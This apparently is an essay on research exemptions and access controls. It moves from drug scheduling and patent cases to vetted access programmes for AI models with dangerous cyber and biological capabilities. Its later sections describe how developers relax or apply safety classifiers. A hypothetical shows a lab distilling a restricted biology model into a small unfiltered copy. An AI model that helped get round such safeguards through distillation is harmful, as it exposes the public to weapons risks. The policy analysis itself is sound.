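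On 25 June 2018, the FDA announced that it had approved Epidiolex for seizures in two rare, severe forms of epilepsy, in patients aged two and older. It was the first medicine made from the cannabis plant to get FDA approval. FDA head Scott Gottlieb said in DEA's *FDA-approved drug Epidiolex placed in schedule V of Controlled Substance Act* (2018) that "adequate and well-controlled clinical studies" supported the decision.

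The company still could not market Epidiolex, because it remained in schedule I. The DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2018), published in the Federal Register, explains that FDA approval gave the drug an accepted medical use, so it no longer belonged in that schedule. But the DEA could not release it from control, because the United States had joined the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, a 1961 treaty that covers cannabis extracts and requires a permit for every import and export.

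The DEA could have put Epidiolex in schedule II, where the permit requirement applies automatically. But the health department had found that the drug had very low potential for abuse and recommended schedule V, the least restrictive. The DEA chose schedule V and amended its regulations to keep requiring import permits. Its order took effect on 28 September, about three months after the FDA's approval. The Hospitalist (2018) reported that the company expected Epidiolex to be on the market within six weeks.

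The new authorisation covered only finished, FDA-approved medicines that contained CBD from cannabis and no more than 0.1% THC, the compound that makes people high. The bulk cannabis material used to make Epidiolex stayed in schedule I, as did unapproved CBD extracts that met the legal definition of marijuana. GW's approval did not extend to a rival's similar extract, which needed its own FDA approval. The law has since changed, and Epidiolex left the controlled schedules in 2020.

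The FDA decided whether the drug was safe and effective, the health department assessed how likely people were to abuse it, and the DEA decided what controls it needed. None of them had to judge whether the earlier research had been sincere. GW had wanted a product from the start, and this did not count against the trials or the approval. A company in this position has no reason to disguise its plans as pure science, because it can do the research openly and cannot sell the result without approval either way.

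### Testing a patented drug before the patent ends

American patent law has a research permission designed for commercial products. Normally, no one may make or use a patented invention without the owner's consent, even in a laboratory. In 1984, Congress added an exemption for uses "reasonably related" to preparing information for the authorities that regulate drugs. Dorsey & Whitney's *Merck v. Integra* (2005) explains that the exemption exists because a maker of generic drugs needs test results to get FDA approval. If it could begin testing only when the patent expired, the patent's owner would keep its monopoly for as long as the tests and the approval took. The exemption lets the generic company prepare while the patent is in force, but the company can't sell the drug until the patent expires.

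The exemption also covers new drugs. The German company Merck KGaA paid the Scripps Research Institute in California to study small protein fragments that block the growth of new blood vessels, which tumours need. In 1994, a Scripps scientist, David Cheresh, used one of the fragments to reverse tumour growth in chicken embryos. Merck then promised $6 million over three years for further tests, and in 1997 Scripps chose the most promising of three candidates for testing in humans. Integra Lifesciences and the Burnham Institute, which owned patents covering the fragments, had sued in 1996, and a jury awarded them $15 million.

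The appeals court ruled against Merck on the exemption because it saw the work as general research to find new drugs, not as testing for the FDA. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reasoning in *Merck KGaA v. Integra Lifesciences I, Ltd* (2005). Drug development involves trial and error, so a company can't know in advance which candidate it will submit. The exemption can therefore protect experiments on candidates that fail, and experiments whose results never reach the FDA. The company needs only a reasonable basis for believing that the compound may work and that the experiment would produce the kind of information the FDA considers.

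The Court said the patent exemption does not cover basic research on a compound by someone who has no particular drug in mind and no reasonable belief that the compound will have the intended effect. A plan to develop a product therefore helps to make the testing lawful, whereas research permissions usually favour work without a commercial aim. Under Britain's section 29A, for example, such a plan could make the copying unlawful. The Court did not decide whether the exemption covers research tools, which are patented inventions that scientists use to study something else.

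### University research as business

In *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), the Federal Circuit, the federal appeals court for patent cases, almost eliminated an older exemption that judges had created for experiments and that scientists doing basic research might hope to rely on. John Madey, a physicist, moved his laser laboratory from Stanford to Duke in 1989. He personally owned two patents that covered some of the equipment. Duke removed him as the laboratory's director in 1997, and he resigned the next year. He sued because the university kept using the equipment.

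The trial court accepted that Duke's use was experimental and non-profit, but the appeals court held that the exemption covered only work done "for amusement, to satisfy idle curiosity, or for strictly philosophical inquiry". The judges reasoned that a university's legitimate business is to educate students and do research, and that research projects also bring it prestige, grants and staff. Duke's research therefore served its business even if the research had no commercial application. The appeals court sent the case back to the trial court to apply this test.

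Saunders (2003), in the *Yale Law Journal*, argues that the court was wrong to treat competition for prestige, students and grants as a business interest. The criticism is persuasive because almost any serious research would fail the court's test. The judges had some reason to be sceptical of Duke's non-profit status, since the university earned substantial revenue from licensing its own patents. But they could have asked whether this particular use of Madey's lasers was commercial, as the US Copyright Office would with a non-profit's dataset.

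Together, *Madey* and *Merck* leave academic scientists worse off than drug companies. If a biologist studies a patented molecule only to learn how it works, the old exemption doesn't cover her because her research is too serious, and the new one doesn't because her work is too far from a product. Patent owners seldom sue such researchers, and Weschler argues in *The Informal Experimental Use Exception* that owners often have an interest in letting non-commercial research continue. But the biologist cannot rely on that tolerance if she falls out with the owner, as Duke did with Madey.

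### Hospira's 21 batches

In another case, a company went beyond the patent exemption. Hospira wanted to sell its own version of Epogen, Amgen's drug for anaemia, and made 21 batches of the active substance while seeking FDA approval. Amgen sued. According to Justia's *Amgen Inc. v. Hospira, Inc* (2019), the jury considered each batch separately, found that the exemption protected seven of them, and awarded Amgen $70 million. The appeals court upheld the verdict.

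Hospira had tested the other 14 batches, but its records showed that it planned to use what was left commercially. IP Update's *Slipping Through the Cracks of the § 271(e)(1) Safe Harbor* reports that Hospira first labelled these batches "commercial inventory" and changed the label after Amgen sued. Wilson Sonsini quotes the trial court's warning that, under Hospira's argument, a single "token" submission to the FDA could excuse a whole batch made for sale.

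The law firm Morgan Lewis stresses that the courts look at the specific act of infringement, not at how a company later uses the results. If Hospira had made a batch only for required tests, it could have used the data to win approval and sell the drug after the patent expired. The Hamburg courts treated LAION similarly, but Kneschke had only job titles and an old chat to show what LAION had planned, while Amgen could point to numbered batches and company records.

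### What makes these permits enforceable

A chemical is much easier to control than a file. If a laboratory gives away five grams of a drug, a careful inspector will notice that they are gone. The pothole laboratory would still have its model's weights after giving them away, so an auditor who finds the file on the server learns nothing about other copies. DeepMind's identifiers for AlphaFold 3 can help trace a leaked copy once somebody finds it, but they can't show that a leak has happened before then.

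Inspectors also need to know where to look. The chemical treaty limits large-scale work to a few declared facilities, and the DEA knows every site where a registered researcher keeps a schedule I drug. The DEA can inspect those sites without first proving a violation. A photographer who suspects a university of misusing its research exception has no such right and may have to sue before seeing any records.

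Requiring approval before sale adds another check at a point when a product is hard to hide. A company could perhaps conceal a few grams of an unapproved drug, but it could not supply pharmacies across the country without someone asking whether the drug was approved. Many duties under the EU's AI Act also apply from when a product reaches the market, but a company can release most general-purpose models without anyone's prior approval.

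These controls do not stop people who never apply for a permit, such as those who run illegal fentanyl laboratories. The permits also do little to control what scientists learn. A chemist who has lawfully made a Schedule 1 chemical still knows how to make it after leaving the laboratory, and the treaty's limits on quantities do not apply to a published method. For ordinary medicines, the freedom to share methods is valuable because other scientists can check the results and build on them. It is more dangerous when the knowledge could help someone make a weapon, and an AI model with advanced biological capabilities would hold such knowledge in a file that is easy to copy.

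## Vetted access to AI models with dangerous cyber and biological capabilities

Some AI models are so good at attacking software or designing biological agents that their developers do not offer them to everyone. They keep the weights on their own computers and give access only to users they have checked, an arrangement called vetted access. Because users never receive the weights, this avoids some of the problems that make files harder to control than chemicals. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such programmes. Both check who a user is more closely than why the user wants the model, and neither limits its cyber programme to non-commercial work.

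### Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders a head start over attackers. About 50 organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June and that about 150 more organisations were due to join.

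Glasswing's members are now moving into the highest tier of a wider scheme. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, each of which relaxes the safeguards on several Claude models:

| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations |
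| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test a system, and writing the tools for them | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews in collaboration with the US government | Up to 25 |

An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work, and for the higher tiers Anthropic also wants evidence it can check, such as a testing firm's accreditation. A company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. This confirmation is more useful than a statement of good intentions because Anthropic could check it with the system's owner.

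No tier requires the work to be research. Approved users may work on their own organisation's code, products and infrastructure, whether or not the organisation makes a profit, and may independently look for flaws under other companies' bug bounty programmes. They need separate approval for each service or product they offer to customers. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which the firm's staff operate the model and the customer sees only finished work. It also accepts applications for some defensive products whose users can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts. Anthropic may remove users who serve customers without approval.

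This rule requires new authorisation when access to the model's capabilities extends to a wider circle of users, regardless of profit. A bank can use the model to protect a business worth billions without applying again, while a charity that scanned other charities' websites for free would probably have to apply. The distinction makes sense for a dangerous model because an attacker might reach it through any new group of users. Anthropic has also loosened the rule as it gained experience. In October it was not yet reviewing applications for any products. Its own security product, Claude Security, runs on the restricted model Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

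Anthropic stores users' prompts to Mythos models and the models' responses for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. Some organisations are exempt, and Anthropic is preparing a system that would monitor data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Thirty days is long enough to catch someone attacking a hospital, but records kept only that long are little help in reconstructing how a laboratory used the model over a three-year project.

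Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. Some acts, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, are forbidden in every tier.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and later added tiers for people willing to prove that they work as defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI's form for organisations is now titled *Request Daybreak Access*.

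Individuals go through a government ID check and bank-style identity screening. Since 1 September they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login tied to a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members without one keep their accounts but go back to the standard models. The passkey requirement guards against attackers using stolen passwords to get access approved for someone else.

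Organisations have to describe their professional use of the model, and OpenAI may ask for more information before and after it grants access. Under terms that OpenAI published with the programme's earlier name, the applicant's answers become part of the contract, so a company that lied about its plans would be in breach from the first day. If somebody uses a company's credentials in violation of the terms and a third party claims damages, the company has to cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on the company's liability do not apply (OpenAI exempts government bodies that cannot legally agree to this). This liability gives a company a good reason to supervise its staff, at least if it has money to lose.

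OpenAI admits that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Such checks are much better at identifying someone who has misused a model than someone who plans to. They still have some deterrent value, because a person who has shown a passport cannot easily open a second account under another name.

### Programmes for biology

The restricted model Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same weights as Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy, but Fable has extra safeguards that block or limit its answers in risky areas. Anthropic reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a set of scientific computing tasks, and attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards took effect. The safeguards therefore hinder the average scientist very little, but they hinder biologists much more, since in August Fable models were still blocking professional questions on biology and drug development,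 according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*.

At that time, Anthropic was building an access programme for life scientists with the US government and had enrolled its first participants. Researchers can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through this Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval for cyber work does not cover biology, because each programme relaxes only the safeguards in its own field. Anthropic has also made exceptions for particular projects. Scientists who win one of its *Rare disease research grants* may be eligible for an exemption from the biology classifiers, the automated filters that block risky requests.

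OpenAI describes a narrower scheme in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. It admits only select institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and reviews their biosafety and security controls as well as the intended use. Members get more detailed answers on subjects relevant to both medicine and weapons, though OpenAI still blocks requests related to weapons and monitors use. The company acknowledges that its ordinary safeguards cause "high friction" for some honest researchers.

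Purpose matters more in decisions about access to biological capabilities than to cyber capabilities. One reason may be that a tester who attacks a computer system can show the owner's written consent, but no comparable document exists for a question about a virus. The reviewer of a biology request has to judge the project and the laboratory proposing it.

Anthropic's non-commercial conditions apply mostly to things it gives away. Its free seats for scientists are limited to principal investigators at academic or non-profit institutions, but this limit isn't used to determine who may see dangerous answers. Anthropic does a separate biosecurity assessment of every application for its research credits.

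### Managed access to biological tools and data

Universities build many of the specialised AI tools for biology, such as programs that design proteins, and usually publish the code and weights, so no company controls who uses them. Carter, Wheeler and colleagues considered two ways to address this in *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024), a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks. One is managed access, in which developers give a tool only to people with a legitimate use for it. The other is to build safeguards into the tool.

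Managed access goes against the habits of the field and costs money. A doctoral student can upload a design program in an afternoon, but cannot check the identity of everyone who wants it for the next ten years. An outside body would probably have to vet users for many tools at once. It would also need to be selective about which tools it restricts, since most biological tools pose no special danger and scientists will quickly rebuild a useful tool they cannot get freely, as they did with AlphaFold 3.

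Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the tree of life, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants. But anyone with the weights and the missing genomes can train the model further. Some biosecurity researchers therefore propose restricting the small part of biological data that would best teach a model what makes a pathogen more harmful, and leaving the rest open.

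This is more feasible for data that do not exist yet. Nobody can withdraw a genome that has been in public databases for years, but new laboratory measurements are expensive and come from relatively few places. A repository could let approved scientists analyse them over a secure connection without giving them the files. American universities are allowed to do something similar with the books they decrypt for text mining.

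Most of these safeguards depend on companies and scientists acting voluntarily. In *Anthropic report*, the physician Céline Gounder (2026) complains that Anthropic's own blocking of risky biology work is voluntary, and points to gaps in the screening of DNA orders and in federal rules for risky research. Screening matters because a design on a computer harms nobody until someone makes the physical material.

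### How export rules treat published research

Export controls restrict who abroad may receive sensitive technology, and sometimes which foreign nationals may receive it within the country. They include one of the oldest research exemptions, which has almost the opposite effect when the research produces a dangerous model.

The US Export Administration Regulations do not cover technology or software that results from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Research is fundamental if it is in science, engineering or mathematics and scientists ordinarily publish and share such results widely. The researchers must not have accepted restrictions on publication for proprietary or national security reasons. A sponsor may review a paper before publication to protect a patent or remove its own confidential information, but may not keep the results secret.

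Research with a commercial sponsor can qualify for the exemption, but only while the results remain open. This is an unusual change-of-purpose rule because a laboratory can lose its exemption by keeping results secret. If a university or company decides to keep a result proprietary, that result can become subject to the regulations, though whether anyone then needs a licence depends on the technology, the destination and the recipient.

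Exempting published research from the regulations makes sense for ordinary science, because a government gains nothing by stopping a scientist from telling a foreign colleague what both can read in a journal. Since 1985, US policy has been to classify federally funded research if it needs controlling and leave the rest unrestricted. But a model that can help design a hazardous agent is most dangerous when anyone can download it, and publishing it takes it outside the regulations. A start-up that keeps the same model on a guarded server may need a licence to share it with one foreign partner.

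A university that accepts a developer's limits on publishing its results in order to get vetted access may no longer be doing fundamental research in the legal sense. Its lawyers would then have to consider whether foreign students in the laboratory may see those results. Releasing weights under a research-only licence that forbids users to pass them on probably does not count as publication, because the regulations require published software to be available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further.

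An export rule could also require a licence to deploy a restricted model overseas but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or an API. Such a rule would not cover the form of access that Anthropic and OpenAI rely on.

In June 2026, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic block foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. DIGIT reported that the controls were later lifted. The episode caused considerable disruption, but it showed that a government can cut off a large group of users from a hosted model within days, which it could not have done if the weights had been published.

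### A university laboratory that founds a company

Suppose a developer lets a university's vaccine laboratory use a restricted biology model on the developer's servers. The model can help design both vaccines and hazardous agents. Over two years, the laboratory collects thousands of the model's answers and adds its own measurements. The laboratory then uses this dataset to train a much smaller model that runs on a single university computer. Two of its members later start a company to sell vaccine design to drug makers, and they take the dataset and the small model with them.

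Everyone in this story is honest, but the small model could still be dangerous because it may have kept some of the original's hazardous abilities without any of the developer's filters. A thief could use a copy without an account, and no one would see the thief's questions.

If the developer judges the laboratory's purpose only when the laboratory applies, the laboratory passes, and nobody would have a reason to look again when the founders form a company. The developer could act only if the application had been false, and it was true. This approach suited LAION because scientists needed certainty and the photographers' possible loss was financial. Here the risk depends on where the small model goes next, which no application could have shown. By the time the founders register their company, the dataset and the model already exist, and the developer cannot control either.

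The developer could instead attach a lasting limit, such as a ban on training other models on the answers. It would also have a commercial reason to do so, since this kind of training, called distillation, can produce a rival. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) treats distillation as one of seven kinds of harmful activity, alongside fraud and biological misuse. The developer might notice thousands of systematic questions that look like an attempt to build a training set, but it would not see the training itself, which takes place on the university's computer.

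The university's technology transfer office, which licenses inventions to companies, would see the handover, but it could enforce the limit only if the laboratory had told it about the terms. The developer could close the account and sue the university for breach, but a claim against the company would be weaker because the company never accepted the terms. The small model, and any copies the laboratory had sent to collaborators, would work just as well after the account was closed.

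Duties that begin when a product reaches the market would come even later. Customers and competitors would notice the company's service, and European authorities could then ask which duties under the AI Act apply, though there might be very few. A model that only designs proteins would normally not meet the Commission's test for general-purpose models, and vaccine design is not obviously a high-risk use. A medicines regulator would examine the vaccine, not the software that suggested it. A regulator might be able to stop the sales, but that would not undo a theft from the university computer a year before the launch.

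A requirement for new authorisation suits this case better. The laboratory would have to ask the developer before giving the dataset or the small model to the company, as Anthropic's cyber customers must ask before they serve clients. The developer could examine the company's security, staff and customers, and could insist that the small model run only on monitored servers. The requirement works only if somebody asks, and two founders who regard the small model as their own work may not think to. The technology transfer office could catch the omission if the access contract required it to obtain the developer's consent before signing any licence.

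Public oversight may shrink when work moves from a university to a start-up. The draft biosafety policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* would cover all research funded by the US National Institutes of Health, whatever the amount, and some research the agency does not fund, depending on the institution. It would probably cover the university, but might well not cover a start-up with only private investors. Because the policy concerns work with biohazards, it may not cover a model on a server at either one.

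Even a timely refusal would leave the small model at the university, where it was already at risk of theft. The laboratory should therefore need authorisation before training the model, not just before transferring it. At that stage, the developer could test a trial version for hazardous abilities or offer to host the training on its own servers. Pharmacologists already need similar approval for each new experiment with a banned drug.

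If an audit finds the small model three years later and shows that it can do serious harm, the last resort is to delete it. The US orders to delete models rested on deception or unlawful data collection, and the laboratory was guilty of neither. A duty to delete would have to be in the contract, or in a law that does not yet exist. The company could then erase the copies it knows about and sign a statement, but an inspector could not confirm that no others remain. Nobody can switch off access to the small model in minutes, as the developer can with the original.

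The creation of the small model is therefore the moment that matters most, though it is routine in ordinary academic work. Nobody signs, ships or pays for anything, and only the laboratory's members would know it had happened. Requiring authorisation at that point would prevent other scientists from downloading the model to check the results. That restriction would be too severe for most models, but it is acceptable for the few that could help someone make a weapon, provided outside scientists can still test the model on a secure server.

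### Objections to purpose as a test for access

A user's stated purpose is hard to check. Anthropic's September report describes five cases in which people used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic did not assert that they intended harm, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate, because the work that leads to vaccines can also help someone engineer a dangerous pathogen. Anthropic shut down the scientists' work despite this uncertainty.

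This is strong evidence for the objection. Anthropic had the conversations themselves, far more than Kneschke had when he sued LAION, and still could not establish the purpose. An inspector at a chemical laboratory can at least compare the quantity produced with the declared study, but a conversation has no such measure. Stopping the work was probably right given the stakes, but if the scientists were honest, they lost a useful tool for questions their job required them to ask.

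A programme can consider an applicant's stated purpose without relying on it. It can check facts that go with a legitimate purpose, such as an employer, a biosafety committee or a publication record, and then monitor whether the user's questions match the project. If a scientist applied to study one virus but spends a month asking about another, the programme can ask why. These checks do not reveal what someone intends, but they make a false story harder to maintain and give an honest scientist a way to answer suspicion. The five cases do not show whether such vetting works because, with one exception, the misuse in Anthropic's report involved models outside the restricted Fable and Mythos classes.

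Another objection is that a research or non-commercial condition would make the public less safe by excluding many of the people who most need the models, such as the engineers of a payment network. Companies run most of the software that attackers target, and most of Glasswing's launch partners were companies. Security vendors have joined too. Lagonsin (2026), in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*, reports that ArmorCode's research and engineering teams would use Claude to study how separate flaws combine into larger risks.

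This objection is decisive for cyber security, and both developers have acted on it. It is nearly as strong in biology, where companies make most vaccines and medicines. The useful part of the old distinction is the limit on passing access to others, though even that causes some trouble. A firm paid to test other companies' systems can get Red Team Access but cannot use it for clients until Anthropic approves the service separately. This seems worth the extra week or so, because a client's approval of a test doesn't show how carefully the firm guards its accounts.

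Any access rule is limited by the fact that nobody can recall a model's weights once they are out. LLaMA's weights leaked a week after their release to researchers. Hosted access avoids this problem as long as the developer keeps the weights secure, but another developer may publish a model with the same abilities, and users can distil parts of the original from its answers. Vetted access therefore mainly delays the spread of dangerous capabilities.

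That time helps more in cyber security than in biology. If a company repairs a flaw during a six-month head start, attackers who later get a similar model can't exploit it. Nobody can protect a population in six months against everything a biology model might help design. Delay still helps if governments use it to improve DNA screening and stock medicines, but vetted access alone does neither. The case for keeping a dangerous model's weights permanently closed is therefore stronger in biology.

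Knowledge is harder to control than access, because a scientist who leaves the vaccine laboratory loses her login but remembers which approaches worked. Anthropic lets organisations in its two higher cyber tiers add only people from the team named in the application. This limits how many people learn something dangerous, but those people can still change jobs. What they know about a particular security flaw becomes useless once someone repairs it, whereas biological knowledge may stay dangerous for decades.

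A contract can't stop scientists from taking what they learn from these models to a new employer unless it forbids them to work elsewhere, which would be unfair and unenforceable. It is better to withhold the few most hazardous answers even from approved users, as OpenAI does, although an honest vaccine researcher may occasionally miss something useful. Most of what people learn from these models is ordinary expertise, and society benefits when they use it in a new job.

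Vetting favours large institutions. OpenAI's biology programme admits only select institutions with service agreements. Independent researchers can reach only the lowest tier of Anthropic's cyber programme. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can apply for Red Team Access, but it must be at least a year old, employ two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. A large bank can meet the requirements for background checks and company-controlled devices with the staff it already has.

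Foreign organisations face a further obstacle. Under the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic may refuse an organisation because of the legal environment in which it operates or the risk that someone could compel it to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These risks are real, but because Anthropic reviews the highest tier together with the US government, an electricity company in another country needs an American decision before it can use that tier to test its own grid.

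According to a support reply in the OpenAI forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, staff cannot override a failed check or give details about it, and the programme does not allow retries or appeals. Anthropic lets people apply again after seven days, which is fairer to applicants whose documents were unclear.

An attacker can more easily steal a password from a three-person laboratory than from a bank with a security department, so a developer can reasonably refuse applicants who cannot protect their accounts. Refusing them without offering a way to meet the standard is less reasonable. A developer could let small teams work in a secure environment that it runs, so that they would not need to build their own. A university could vouch for an independent scientist and accept responsibility for the account. Developers could also give reasons for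 a refusal and let someone outside the team that made the decision review it. Few applicants would need that review, but it would help independent researchers, who have no account manager to contact about a refusal.
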